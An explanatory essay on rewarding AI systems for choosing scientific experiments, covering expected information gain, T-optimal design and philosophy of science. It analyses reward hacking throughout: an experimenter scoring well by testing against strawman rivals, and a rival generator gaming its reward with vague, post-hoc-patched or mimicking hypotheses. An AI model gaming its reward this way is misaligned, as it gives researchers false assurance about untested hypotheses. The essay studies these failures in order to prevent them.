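# Training a second model to propose the strongest rival hypotheses in AI-run science

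## Why weak rivals earn easy rewards, and the two-model remedy

AI systems now do parts of scientific research that used to need a person, including choosing experiments. The result of a good experiment counts for one explanation and against another, so one way to train a model to choose experiments is to reward it when its choices tell competing explanations apart. But the reward depends on which explanations are competing, and a model can score well by testing its preferred explanation against an alternative that no specialist would defend. One proposed remedy is to train a second model to find the alternatives that are hardest to dismiss.

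The *experimenter* is the model that chooses the experiment, and the *favoured hypothesis* is the explanation it is currently testing. A *strawman rival* is an alternative so weak that refuting it teaches almost nothing about the favoured hypothesis. The second model, the *rival generator*, must propose *admissible rivals*, which are alternatives that fit the existing data within a stated tolerance and follow the other rules of the contest. The *strongest rival* is the admissible rival that the chosen experiment distinguishes least from the favoured hypothesis. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a training run of the whole scheme, so most of the evidence comes from studies of its parts and of closely related methods.

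### An older ideal

In 1890 the geologist T. C. Chamberlin warned in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* that a researcher who comes up with an original explanation soon feels "parental affection" for it and, without noticing, picks out the facts that suit it. He recommended developing every tenable explanation from the start so that the researcher doesn't become attached to just one.

In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt described a routine for testing rival hypotheses. Researchers devise alternative hypotheses, design an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, run it cleanly, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that remain. Platt also suggested asking anyone who describes an experiment, "what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?" A researcher who has disproved only a strawman can answer truthfully and still have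 learned almost nothing.

Researchers often fail to test a hypothesis against strong rivals. Betini, Avgar and Fryxell (2017), in *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?*, sampled 100 papers from five leading journals and found that only about a fifth tested more than one hypothesis and eight tested more than two. *A modern method of multiple working hypotheses to improve inference in ecology* (2020) calls the null hypothesis of ordinary significance testing a strawman. Training gives a model an added incentive to choose weak rivals, because its reward goes up when it does.

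### Paying a model for information

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something (here, it proposes an experiment), a program scores the attempt, and an update adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model doesn't need examples of good experiments, but training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not the designers intended it.

For experiments the usual score is *expected information gain*, which Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, trace to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about which hypothesis is true that an experiment should bring. To compute it, start with a list of hypotheses and give each a weight, its current probability of being the true one. Shannon entropy, written H, measures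 how uncertain that list is. Two equally likely hypotheses amount to one bit of uncertainty, and a 90:10 split amounts to about 0.47 bits. Each hypothesis also assigns a probability to every possible result of the experiment, so Bayes' rule gives the new weights, and the new entropy, that would follow from each result. Then:

expected information gain = H(weights now) − average of H(weights after the result)

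The average weights each possible result by its probability under the whole weighted list of hypotheses. A single surprising result can leave a researcher less certain, but the average reduction in uncertainty is never negative.

Information gain is better than other scores for learning because it avoids a fault that *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) identifies. The paper compares several rules that reward changes in belief, and shows that rules rewarding only the amount of change can give a string of small updates more reward than one experiment that reveals everything, even when the string reveals strictly less.

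Expected information gain also works as a training signal, at least in games. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained a small language model on Twenty Questions, where the hidden animal stands for the true hypothesis and each question is an experiment. A larger model estimated how likely each of 200 animals was to produce a "yes", "no" or "maybe", and the reward was the question's expected information gain over those 200 animals. The trained model solved more games than the untrained one, including when the hidden item was a plant, celebrity or country, categories it had not seen in training.

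### The strawman loophole

Suppose a bed of seedlings is growing badly, and the favoured hypothesis is that the soil lacks nitrogen. The test is to add a general-purpose fertiliser and see whether the seedlings recover. If the soil lacks nitrogen, they should recover with probability 0.9. The only alternative on the list is that noise from a nearby road is stunting them. Fertiliser does nothing about noise, so under that hypothesis the probability of recovery is 0.1.

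With equal weights, the initial uncertainty is one bit. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the nitrogen hypothesis rises to 90% if the seedlings recover and falls to 10% if they don't. Either result leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the test has an expected gain of about 0.53 bits and costs only a bag of fertiliser.

A more serious rival than road noise is that the soil lacks phosphorus. General-purpose fertiliser also contains phosphorus, so this rival predicts recovery with probability 0.7. Recovery is now likely under either hypothesis, and seeing it raises the probability of the nitrogen hypothesis only from 50% to about 56%. A failure to recover would be more informative, lowering the probability from 50% to 25%, but there is only a one in five chance of that result. The average gain is about 0.05 bits, less than a tenth of the gain from the same test against road noise.

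The rival hypothesis also affects which test is worth running. Nitrogen without phosphorus would separate the two soil hypotheses well. If recovery under that treatment has a probability of 0.1 on the phosphorus hypothesis, the gain against that hypothesis returns to 0.53 bits. If road noise is the only rival, the experimenter has no reason to prefer nitrogen alone, because both treatments earn the same 0.53 bits.

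All of this assumed equal weights. Suppose a second bed, just as close to the road, is doing fine, and that this makes the old data 99 times as probable if nitrogen is the cause as if noise is. Bayes' rule then turns equal starting weights into 99% for nitrogen and 1% for noise. The expected gain from the same fertiliser test against the same strawman falls to about 0.02 bits, because a 99:1 split holds only 0.08 bits of uncertainty in total. The loophole therefore depends on who sets the weights and who supplies the rivals.

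Honest weights stop the experimenter from collecting an easy reward, but given the seedlings, I would not call the problem solved.

If the list of hypotheses omits phosphorus, correct weighting will put nitrogen at 99% and make it seem that there is almost nothing left to learn. This is *false assurance*, confidence in a hypothesis based only on its success against weak rivals.

An experiment by Kriz and colleagues gives evidence that a poor set of rivals spoils the reward. They trained one version of their model with a list of 100 varied animals and another with a list of 100 mammals, then had both play games with animals of every kind. When the list contains only mammals, the question "Is it a mammal?" earns almost no reward, though it is an excellent opening question. The mammal-trained model solved 16.7% of games, compared with 41.3% for the other, and did worse even when the hidden animal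 was a mammal. It also had narrower practice games, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment doesn't show that a model will seek out a poor set of rivals, because the researchers narrowed the list themselves.

A model often has the means to seek out weak rivals. In Hartmann and colleagues' system, the model being trained supplies both the candidate answers and the probabilities used to calculate its own information reward. A filter serves as a crude admissibility rule by removing candidates that contradict earlier answers, and the remaining candidates count equally. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents infer scientific laws, requires the agent to name at least two hypotheses before each experiment, along with its confidence in each and what each predicts, but it does not require the hypotheses to be good.

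However, both set-ups also check the model against something outside it. Hartmann and colleagues add a reward for naming the hidden target, and Zhao and colleagues score the final law on inputs the agent has not seen. Padding the list with weak candidates earns nothing on either measure, but open research has no answer key of this kind.

Models' tendency to exploit gaps in their rewards is well documented. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 collection of such cases, concludes that agents maximising a fixed objective often satisfy the task as written rather than as its designers meant it. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that AI research agents in the Station environment have often chased shallow rewards of little scientific value. Neither work is about strawman rivals in particular, and no published training run seems to have shown a model learning to propose them.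 The reasons to expect it are the arithmetic above and models' long record of exploiting such gaps.

### A second model to supply the rivals

The simplest fix is to tell the experimenter to criticise itself. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes something close to this, in which the agent that produces an analysis also suggests alternative explanations and runs the checks most likely to refute its conclusion. The paper's own demonstration gives some reason to doubt this approach. Two agents analysed the same US health survey with opposite goals, and both used defensible methods. The agent told to find that vitamin D goes with less depression found a small but statistically significant association (p = 0.0006), while the agent told to find no correlation found none (p = 0.855). If an agent's goal influences its analysis this easily, a critic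 probably needs a goal of its own.

The two-model scheme makes the contest a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Adding a second model is not enough by itself, because a partner that shared the experimenter's reward would do best by proposing weak rivals that are easy to rule out. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026), a study of agents that train alongside a changing bank of skills, includes a short proof of the general point. Further training raises the first player's worst case among the nearby options when the second player selects whatever hurts the first most, but training no longer has that pressure to improve the worst case when the second player selects whatever helps.

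Suppose both models see the seedling data: one bed is failing, and another, equally close to the road, is healthy. The experimenter states its favoured hypothesis, a lack of nitrogen, and commits to testing it with the general-purpose fertiliser. The rival generator then looks for an alternative. Road noise is inadmissible because it fits the healthy bed badly. A lack of phosphorus fits both beds and predicts nearly the same test result as a lack of nitrogen, so the generator proposes that. When the test is run, the seedlings recover. The weights move from 50:50 to about 56:44, and the experimenter is rewarded with its expected gain of only 0.05 bits.

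Over many rounds, these low rewards should teach the experimenter to choose different tests. Plain nitrogen would rule out the phosphorus rival, so the generator would have to propose another, perhaps a root infection that well-fed seedlings can outgrow. The experimenter does best by choosing a test that still earns a reward against the strongest rival the generator could propose. Statisticians call this a max-min objective. The setup resembles a debate between two models, except that an experimental result can settle it.

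### Two ways to pay the rival generator

So far the generator's pay has been vague, and there are two quite different ways to fill it in.

A *closeness reward* gives the generator credit for proposing a rival whose predicted results on the chosen test are indistinguishable from those of the favoured hypothesis. It equals the negative of the experimenter's expected information gain, so the game is exactly zero-sum. The program can compute this reward before anyone runs the test.

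A *survival reward* is calculated after the actual result is known. One natural form gives the generator log₂(rival's probability ÷ favoured hypothesis's probability), where each probability is the one that hypothesis assigned to the result. The generator gains one bit if the rival's probability was twice the favoured hypothesis's, and loses one bit if it was half.

The difference between the closeness and survival rewards shows when the favoured hypothesis is false. Suppose the real problem is bad drainage, and seedlings with waterlogged roots recover after fertiliser only 20% of the time. Under the closeness reward, a generator that correctly proposes bad drainage loses about 0.40 bits, because its prediction of 0.2 is far from the favoured 0.9. The phosphorus rival, which is wrong, would lose only 0.05. Training on closeness therefore pushes the generator away from the right answer and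 towards a mistake that resembles the experimenter's. Only the survival reward can reward the generator for finding the truth when the favoured hypothesis is false. On average, it gives bad drainage about 1.97 bits and phosphorus about 1.20.

When the favoured hypothesis is true, the two rewards favour the same kind of rival. On the survival reward, bad drainage then loses about 1.65 bits a round and phosphorus about 0.17. A rival that makes exactly the favoured prediction scores zero, which is the highest possible average. Both versions therefore have to deal with rivals that just copy the favoured hypothesis's predictions.

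The survival reward has its own drawbacks. It requires a real experiment every round, and real results are noisy enough that a wrong rival can be rewarded. Even if nitrogen is the cause, the seedlings fail to recover one time in ten, and the bad-drainage rival then receives 3 bits. Kriz and colleagues met a similar problem when rewarding the experimenter. When they rewarded the information a question yielded in a particular game, instead of the expected amount, the solve rate on animals was 34.0% rather than 43.3%, although the noisier reward did better on celebrities.

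The game also stops being zero-sum if the experimenter keeps its old reward. In the drainage case, the experimenter earns 0.40 bits for a test that separates the hypotheses well, and the generator is likely to gain from the result too. That may be just what we want from two scientists, but it means the simple argument from opposed interests no longer covers the whole game.

Published systems contain parts of this design. *ATLAS* (2026) builds candidate models of how a simulated agent learns, then picks the experiment on which they disagree most, but no opponent searches for the candidate that would spoil the test. *Contrastive Discovery* scores evidence by how it shifts belief across a whole set of competing explanations, and resolves more questions on the same budget than methods that judge one hypothesis at a time. *HypoForge* (2026) is closest in form, pairing a hypothesis generator with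 a second model that criticises its output, an idea borrowed from generative adversarial networks. However, its generator improves by raising a score for scientific quality, not by surviving a test that an opponent chose.

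## Design theory: choosing the test against the best-fitting rival

In 1975 A. C. Atkinson and V. V. Fedorov published a rule, now called T-optimality, for choosing an experiment to distinguish between two models. For each possible experiment, the experimenter fits the rival model as closely as possible to the favoured model's predictions and measures the remaining gap. The best experiment is the one with the largest gap.

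### The criterion

An experiment here is a set of measurements at chosen inputs, such as the heights of seedlings at several doses of fertiliser. In notation adapted from Dette and Titoff's *Optimal Discrimination Designs* (2009), the criterion is:

T(ξ) = min over θ in Θ of Σᵢ wᵢ × [η(xᵢ) − r(xᵢ, θ)]²

- ξ is the design: a list of inputs x₁, x₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to one. A weight of 1/4 means that a quarter of the measurements go to that input.
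- η(x) is the favoured model's prediction at input x, with all its parameters fixed.
- r(x, θ) is the rival's prediction at the same input. θ stands for the rival's adjustable parameters (for a straight line, its height and slope), and Θ is the set of values they may take. Each θ picks out one member of the rival class.

A T-optimal design maximizes T(ξ). This is exactly the max-min objective of the two-model scheme, in which the rival generator searches for the inner minimum and the experimenter chooses the design that gives the outer maximum.

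A larger squared gap gives a statistical test more *power*, meaning a higher probability of rejecting the rival when the favoured model is true. With n measurements and per-measurement noise variance σ², power rises with n × T(ξ) ÷ σ². The squared gap is also closely related to the closeness reward, because with normally distributed noise, T(ξ) ÷ 2σ² is the average information per measurement in favour of the true model over its nearest rival.

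### A parabola against every straight line

Suppose the favoured model is y = x² for inputs between −1 and 1, and the rivals are all the straight lines y = a + bx.

The squared gap between the parabola and the strawman y = 0 is x⁴, which is largest at the two ends, so an experimenter who cares only about this rival puts half the measurements at −1 and half at 1. This design scores 1 against y = 0, the highest possible score. But the line y = 1 meets the parabola at both ends, so it fits the new data perfectly and T(ξ) is zero.

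Now put a share w of the measurements at the centre and split the rest equally between the ends. By symmetry the best-fitting line is flat, and its height is the weighted average of x², which is 1 − w. It misses the parabola by w at the ends and by 1 − w at the centre, so

T(ξ) = (1 − w)w² + w(1 − w)² = w(1 − w)

This is largest when w is 1/2.

| Weights at −1, 0 and 1 | Score against y = 0 | Best-fitting line | Score against that line |
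|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1 | y = 1 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | y = 2/3 | 2/9 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2 | y = 1/2 | 1/4 |

Designs that score higher against the best-fitting line score lower against the strawman, y = 0, so rewarding the experimenter for beating y = 0 pushes it towards the design that can't detect curvature.

More data at the same two inputs won't help. De Boi and Van Soom (2026), in *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test*, simulated 40 noisy measurements of a curve containing a bend cx². With every measurement at the ends, a test for departure from a straight line detected the bend no more often than its 5% false-alarm rate, even at c = 10, when the bend was 200 times the standard deviation of the noise. Moving four of the 40 measurements to the centre let the test detect a bend of c = 0.125 about 68% of the time. By the formula above, T is 0.09c² with those four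 at the centre and 0.25c² with the optimal split, so the design could still be improved a good deal.

De Boi and Van Soom also ran a Bayesian-style test that starts from prior beliefs about the line's height and slope. With all the data at the ends, this test did reject the straight line, 74% of the time at c = 5. It did so only because the line that fitted the data was implausibly high under the prior, and the data still contained no information about curvature. An experimenter rewarded for changes in its own beliefs could mistake this kind of rejection for one caused by a real misfit. Reducing the noise helps to tell the two apart, because evidence from a real misfit grows without limit as the noise shrinks, while evidence from the prior levels off.

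### Why no design scores more than 1/4

The table covers only designs that use three particular inputs, but no other design does better. The line y = 1/2 is never more than 1/2 away from the parabola, so its average squared gap is at most 1/4 wherever the experimenter measures. A rival generator can therefore keep this average from exceeding 1/4 by always proposing that line. The weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 guarantee the experimenter an average of at least 1/4 whichever rival the generator proposes.

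Dette and Titoff prove the general result in terms of the *best uniform approximation*, the rival whose largest gap from the favoured model is smallest. The square of that gap is the highest T that any design can reach, and a T-optimal design uses only inputs where the gap occurs. Here they are −1, 0 and 1, with the parabola above the line at the ends and below it at the centre. Half the measurements go to the centre because the weights have to balance so that no small shift or tilt of the line would improve its fit.

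The theorem also means that moving second gives the generator no advantage if it is shown only the overall design. Being shown a single measurement in advance would help it a great deal, because a straight line can pass through any one or two points on the parabola, so telling a curve from a line takes at least three distinct inputs. In the two-model scheme, the generator responds after the experimenter has committed to a test, so a test at one input would always score zero here unless older data already restrict the line.

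### Adding the data that already exist

Textbook T-optimality lets the rival's parameters roam over the whole of Θ, but an admissible rival must also fit the existing data. If earlier measurements at inputs z₁, z₂, … gave results y₁, y₂, …, the minimum should run only over values of θ that satisfy

Σⱼ [yⱼ − r(zⱼ, θ)]² ≤ c

where c is the tolerance. A correct model with m earlier measurements has an expected sum of mσ², so a sensible c lies somewhat above that. Narrowing the class can only raise T, since the generator has fewer rivals to choose from.

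Earlier data can also change which test is best. Suppose earlier measurements at −1 and 1 both came out close to 1, and (to keep the arithmetic simple) an admissible line must pass within 0.1 of that value at each end. This rules out the strawman y = 0. Every remaining line is at least 0.9 at the centre, where the parabola is zero, so the best design puts all the new measurements there and scores 0.81. If the earlier data had instead fixed the line near zero at the centre, the best design would put all the new measurements at the ends and also score 0.81, whereas that design scored zero when there were no earlier data.

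Laboratories already work in roughly this way. *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control* (Pagnier, Tyloo and colleagues, 2026) compares models of opsins, light-sensitive proteins that produce an electric current in a cell. The program fits two candidate models to existing recordings, computes the light signal on which the fitted models disagree most, applies it to the cell, and refits both models to the new recording before the next round. It separated the candidates in simulation and then in an electrophysiology experiment. The program holds each model's parameters at their fitted values while it designs the signal, so a rival's parameters can change only after the new data arrive. The researchers supplied the list of candidates at the start.

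Atkinson and Fedorov's algorithm for finding a T-optimal design also alternates between fitting and testing. If the parabola example starts with half the measurements at each end, the best line is y = 1. Its largest gap from the parabola is at the centre, so the algorithm moves a small share of the measurements there. The new best line is slightly lower but still has its largest gap at the centre, so more measurements move there, until the gaps at the ends and the centre are equal. Dette, Melas and Guchenko (2018), in *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs*, note that the algorithm converges if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, but that convergence is slow.

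### Several rivals and an uncertain favourite

With several rival classes, Atkinson and Fedorov computed T separately for each and kept the smallest value, so the design is judged against the best-fitting member of the class hardest to distinguish from the favourite. This still requires choosing a favourite. Harman and Müller (2017), in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination*, point to this asymmetry, which is awkward when neither model is a special case of the other. Braess and Dette (2013), in *Optimal Discriminating Designs for Several Competing Regression Models*, treat each model in turn as the favourite and maximise a weighted average of the resulting T values. Each T is still computed against the rival's best-fitting version.

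The favourite's own parameters are often uncertain too. This doesn't change the best design for the parabola, because replacing x² with cx² multiplies every score by c². It matters a lot in some other problems. In *Robust T-Optimal Discriminating Designs*, Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013) examined two standard curves for a response that levels off as the dose rises. A design built on a wrong guess at one parameter (−1/4 when the true value was −1) achieved less than 15% of the best possible score over a wide range of cases.

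Two criteria for choosing a design ξ account for uncertainty in the parameters λ. Both use T(ξ, λ), the design's score if λ is correct. The Bayesian criterion maximises the average of T(ξ, λ) over a prior distribution for λ. The standardised maximin criterion divides T(ξ, λ) by the best score any design could achieve for that λ, which gives the design's *efficiency*, and then maximises the lowest efficiency across the possible values of λ. Without the division, the values of λ that make the models hard to separate under any design would dominate the choice.

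These remedies can lead to very different experiments. Suppose the favourite is y = bx + x², where b could be anywhere between −3.2 and 3.2, and the only rivals are flat lines. The ends are the best place to detect a slope, but detecting the bend also takes measurements at the centre. A Bayesian design that gives equal weight to the efficiency at each value of b puts half the measurements at each end and none at the centre. The standardised maximin design puts 5/16 at each end and 3/8 at the centre. Under Dette and colleagues' formulas, the Bayesian design has the higher average efficiency, about 79% against 68%. But its efficiency falls to zero when b = 0, the original parabola, while the maximin design's never drops below 64%.

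### Evidence on power

Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-Optimal Designs for Discrimination Between Two Polynomial Models*, report the clearest gain in power from a T-optimal design. They simulated 48 measurements under each design from a curve with a cubic term, then tested whether a straight line could explain them. With a cubic coefficient of 1, the test had a power of 0.218 using four equally spaced inputs and 0.301 using the T-optimal design. With a coefficient of 2, the power was 0.638 and 0.896, respectively.

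Dette and Titoff's simulations are less favourable to T-optimal designs. They compared two T-optimal designs, both optimised for a purely cubic departure from a line, with an older kind of design meant to estimate all the extra parameters precisely. The most powerful design depended on the true curve, and the older design always had the most power when the departure was purely quadratic. One of the T-optimal designs also used too few distinct inputs to estimate the full cubic model, so they had to move 2% of the measurements to a fourth input before they could run the usual test. Dette and Titoff show that this shortage is typical of T-optimal designs, so an experimenter may be unable to estimate the model that the test favours.

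Designing an experiment for a range of parameter values helps if the range is reasonable. In their 2013 paper, Dette and colleagues ran 250,000 simulations of 60 measurements each to compare an even spread over ten inputs with two Bayesian designs, one for slope-to-bend ratios of up to 1 and the other for ratios of up to 3. When the true ratio was 1/2, both Bayesian designs had more power than the even spread, and the one with the narrower range had the most. In a second set of simulations, the slope was small and the bend varied. The wide-range design, which put only two of its 60 measurements at the centre, had less power than the even spread once the bend was large.

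These simulations of simple curves, in which the researchers knew the truth, support building a test around the best-fitting rival when the rival class is known. The advantage can disappear quickly when the departure is of a different kind.

### When a language model has to invent the rivals

The theory assumes a rival class specified in advance. Without one, nobody can compute the inner minimum exactly. A generator that searches an open-ended space returns the strongest rival it has found, but a stronger one may exist. The reported score is therefore an upper limit on the real one, and a poor search makes the test look better than it is. If the generator never proposes y = 1, the experimenter measures at the two ends and reports a score of 1 when the correct score is zero.

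The optimal design depends on the list of rivals. Suppose the list contains every straight line and a language model then adds y = |x|. This curve equals the parabola at −1, 0 and 1, where the earlier design takes all its measurements, so that design scores zero against it. The two curves never differ by more than 1/4, so no design can score more than 1/16 once |x| is an admissible rival.

Spreading the measurements evenly gives some protection against this. Over the whole range from −1 to 1, an even spread scores about 0.09 against the best line, roughly a third of the optimum, but it also scores about 0.03 against |x|. Wiens (2009), in *Robust discrimination designs*, points out that the usual methods all assume that one of the listed models has exactly the right form. He surrounds each model with a neighbourhood of similar curves and designs against the least favourable pair. In one example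 with 20 measurements, the ideal design for two exactly known curves put all 20 at a single input. With the wider neighbourhoods he tried, the design spread to ten inputs, and power at the lowest noise level fell from 0.73 to 0.54. His method protects against small errors in the listed models, but a new kind of rival may lie well outside every neighbourhood.

*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) drops the fixed list. A language model proposes functional forms, Bayesian inference weighs them against the data, and the system chooses further experiments in a loop. But the general form of the noise stays fixed for each task, and the theory also assumes a lot about noise. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) counts outliers and wrong noise assumptions as forms of misspecification, in which no setting of the model's parameters matches the process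 that produced the data. If the program estimates the noise from the same data it uses to test a model, it can mistake the model's misfit for noise. In one of De Boi and Van Soom's simulations, three shifted measurements out of 40 raised the estimated noise variance to almost four times its true value, which makes a bad model harder to reject.

T-optimality also assumes the favoured model is true when scoring a design, so it has the same bias as the closeness reward towards rivals whose predictions resemble the favoured model's.

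### Worst case or average case

There is a good argument for averaging over rivals instead of considering only the one that a test separates least from the favourite. Suppose test A separates the favourite from a serious rival by 1 and from a far-fetched rival by 0.01, while test B separates it from both by 0.02. The worst-case rule selects B because its lowest score is higher, even though A gives far more evidence against the serious rival. If the serious rival has 95% of the weight, the average scores are about 0.95 for A and 0.02 for B. A generator that is good at finding odd but admissible rivals could repeatedly cause the worst-case rule to select tests like B.

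*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats design as a zero-sum game against an adversary that distorts how the data arise. An adversary with no limits can make the results unrelated to whatever the experimenter wants to learn, so every design scores zero. Rivals that copy the favourite on every feasible test have the same effect on T. The paper therefore limits how far the adversary can depart from the experimenter's model. Loosening this limit moves the criterion from ordinary expected information gain, which is an average, to a worst case in which no experiment has any value. Setting the limit requires a judgement about how far to trust the model, and setting the tolerance c requires a similar judgement.

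Averaging also has a serious flaw, because somebody must set the weights. If the parabola has just two rivals, y = 0 with a weight of 0.9 and y = 1 with a weight of 0.1, the average squared gap is 0.9 at the ends and 0.1 at the centre. Every measurement then goes to the ends, where y = 1 matches the parabola and can't be ruled out. If the weights are swapped, every measurement goes to the centre, where y = 0 matches the parabola instead. With a fixed list of rivals and fixed weights, spreading the measurements out can't raise the score above that of the best single input, because a mixed design's score is just an average of the scores at its inputs. An experimenter that controls the weights can therefore reopen the strawman loophole without removing any rival from the list.

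Braess and Dette's criterion is a workable compromise because it averages across classes of models but takes the worst case within each class. In the two-model scheme, the generator would search for the worst-case version of each explanation. The weights across explanations would depend on how well each one fits the existing data, and the experimenter should not set them.

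## Philosophical argument: rivals that no test can refute

A straight line makes a definite prediction at every input, so an experimenter can always measure how far it misses. An explanation in words may make no definite prediction, or its author may change the prediction once the result is in. A rival generator rewarded for surviving tests could learn to exploit this, which would be *reward hacking*, or scoring well without doing what the designers wanted the reward to encourage. There is no training run to go on, so the reasons to expect reward hacking come from the scoring rules and from a long argument among philosophers of science about which rival explanations deserve to be taken seriously.

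### Vague rivals

Popper (1962), in *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, recalled how admirers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler saw their theories confirmed everywhere: "Whatever happened always confirmed it." He gave the example of two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both acts by feelings of inferiority, since the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper's remedy was to count a theory as scientific only if some possible observation would prove it wrong, a requirement he called *falsifiability*.

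A vague rival explanation for the failing seedlings is that the bed is "under some kind of stress", which is compatible with both recovery and failure. If the generator earns a point whenever the result doesn't rule out its rival, it can propose stress in every round and earn a point each time.

The contest can't require strict falsifiability, though, because even a hypothesis that gives recovery a probability of 0.9 doesn't rule out failure. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, notes that logic alone never refutes a probabilistic hypothesis, so scientists have to decide to treat it as refutable. The survival reward avoids this problem by scoring in degrees. Every rival must give each possible result a probability, and the probabilities must add up to one, so a rival that spreads its probability widely to allow for everything can give only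 a little to what actually happens.

Suppose a test comes out "yes" 90% of the time. The favoured hypothesis forecasts "yes" with probability 0.9, and the vague rival always says 0.5. On a "yes" the rival loses log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or 0.85 bits. On a "no" it gains log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or 2.32 bits. Its average score per trial is

0.9 × (−0.85) + 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ −0.53 bits

After 20 trials with 18 "yes" results and two "no" results, the odds against the vague rival are 1.8¹⁸ × 0.2², or about 1,570 to 1. After a single trial, the vague rival is ahead one time in ten. After 20 trials, it is ahead only if at least six results are "no", which happens about 1% of the time. Finer measurements also help. If an instrument has ten possible readings and the favoured hypothesis correctly puts 0.91 on one of them and 0.01 on each of the others, a rival that spreads its probability evenly falls behind by an average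 of 2.6 bits per trial.

All this assumes that the favoured hypothesis is right. If bad drainage is the real problem and the seedlings recover only 20% of the time, the vague rival, "some kind of stress", gains 1.69 bits a round because the experimenter is overconfident. Bad drainage gains 1.97, and phosphorus only 1.20. Admitting ignorance deserves more credit than being confidently wrong, but the vague rival still explains nothing. One fix is to score each rival only on how much it improves on a 50:50 forecast. Bad drainage then gains 0.28 bits a round, "some kind of stress" gains nothing, and phosphorus loses 0.49.

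The closeness reward gives less protection because the program computes it before anyone sees a result. On the fertiliser test, the generator loses about 0.15 bits for proposing the vague rival, compared with 0.40 for proposing bad drainage.

### Patched rivals

A generator that can revise its rival after the result will do better still. The revised rival assigns probability one to whatever happened, so it gains 0.15 bits over the favoured hypothesis on every "yes" and 3.32 bits on every "no", an average of 0.47 bits a trial. After the same 20 trials the odds are about 670 to 1 for the rival, even though the favoured hypothesis is exactly right.

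Banning repairs would be a mistake, because scientists repair theories all the time and are often right to. *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (Tulodziecki, 2025) compares two famous repairs to Newtonian astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Leverrier and Adams kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, Neptune, which Galle found in 1846. In 1859 Leverrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and general relativity eventually explained the orbit without it.

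Lakatos judges a repair by whether the new version predicts something its predecessor didn't, and whether at least some of those predictions come true. He calls a series of theories *progressive* if it keeps doing this and *degenerating* if it doesn't. Vulcan was a respectable proposal by this standard because it gave astronomers a place to look, but the prediction failed. Lakatos's stock example of degeneration was Marxism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* quotes him saying that Marxism's defenders protected the theory with assumptions "cooked up after the event".

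Suppose the experimenter gives the failing bed only nitrogen and the seedlings recover, which was unlikely under the rival phosphorus hypothesis. The generator could propose that this bed was an exception, which predicts nothing. It could instead propose that chalky soil had locked up the phosphorus, and that the ammonium in the fertiliser made the soil acid enough to release some. This second explanation would be a proper repair of the hypothesis, because it implies that a nitrate fertiliser, which doesn't acidify the soil, will fail.

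The simplest safeguard is to record each rival's probabilities before the test and to treat a repaired version as a new rival, which can earn rewards only from later results. By itself, this does little to discourage patching, since the generator loses only one round and the repaired version starts with no failures counted against it. Bayes' rule suggests a handicap in the form of a lower starting weight. If the ammonium story is one of 50 equally plausible ways for the phosphorus hypothesis to be true, it should start with a fiftieth of that hypothesis's weight, a handicap of 5.6 bits. Suppose the repaired version gives recovery under nitrogen alone a probability of 0.9, where the original gave it 0.1. Each such recovery then favors the repaired version by 3.2 bits, so two are needed to overcome the handicap.

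Old results should count for something when the program decides how much to believe a rival. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, accepts that anyone can build a rival to fit all the existing data, but sees no reason to think that the data support it equally well, because it matters how the fit came about. Defenders of the particle theory of light could explain the bright spot at the centre of a small disc's shadow by inventing forces that steer particles there, but, as Worrall points out, they had to work backwards from the spot. But the planets' apparent backward motion follows naturally from Copernicus's theory, because we watch them from a moving Earth. That motion supported his theory even though astronomers had known about it for centuries.

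Penalising repairs can also eliminate a good idea. In 1815 the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine measured 35.5, and Prout's supporters spent decades blaming impure samples and proposing new ways to purify them. One ambitious set of proposals, by William Crookes, turned out to be completely wrong. But chlorine is a mixture of two forms that physical methods can separate and chemical methods can't. Lakatos concludes that there was never a reason to eliminate Prout's programme. He lets a programme survive on occasional successes and sets no deadline. That is reasonable advice for a historian, but it doesn't give a rule that a training program could compute. It would be safer to give a failed rival a low weight than to delete it.

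### Mimic rivals

A mimic rival makes the same forecast as the favoured hypothesis on every feasible test, so no result can count against it. The table gives the average survival reward per trial, in bits, when the favoured hypothesis forecasts "yes" with probability 0.9.

| Rival | Favoured hypothesis right ("yes" 90% of the time) | Favoured hypothesis wrong ("yes" 20% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
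| Always forecasts 0.5 | −0.53 | 1.69 |
| Revised after each result | 0.47 | 2.69 |
| Mimic | 0 | 0 |
| Correct forecast | 0 | 1.97 |

Once the program fixes predictions in advance, the survival reward encourages the generator to copy the favoured hypothesis only when that hypothesis is probably right, whereas the closeness reward always encourages copying. If the rival is a copy, the experimenter gets zero reward whatever test it chooses, so training can't teach the experimenter to prefer a good test to a bad one.

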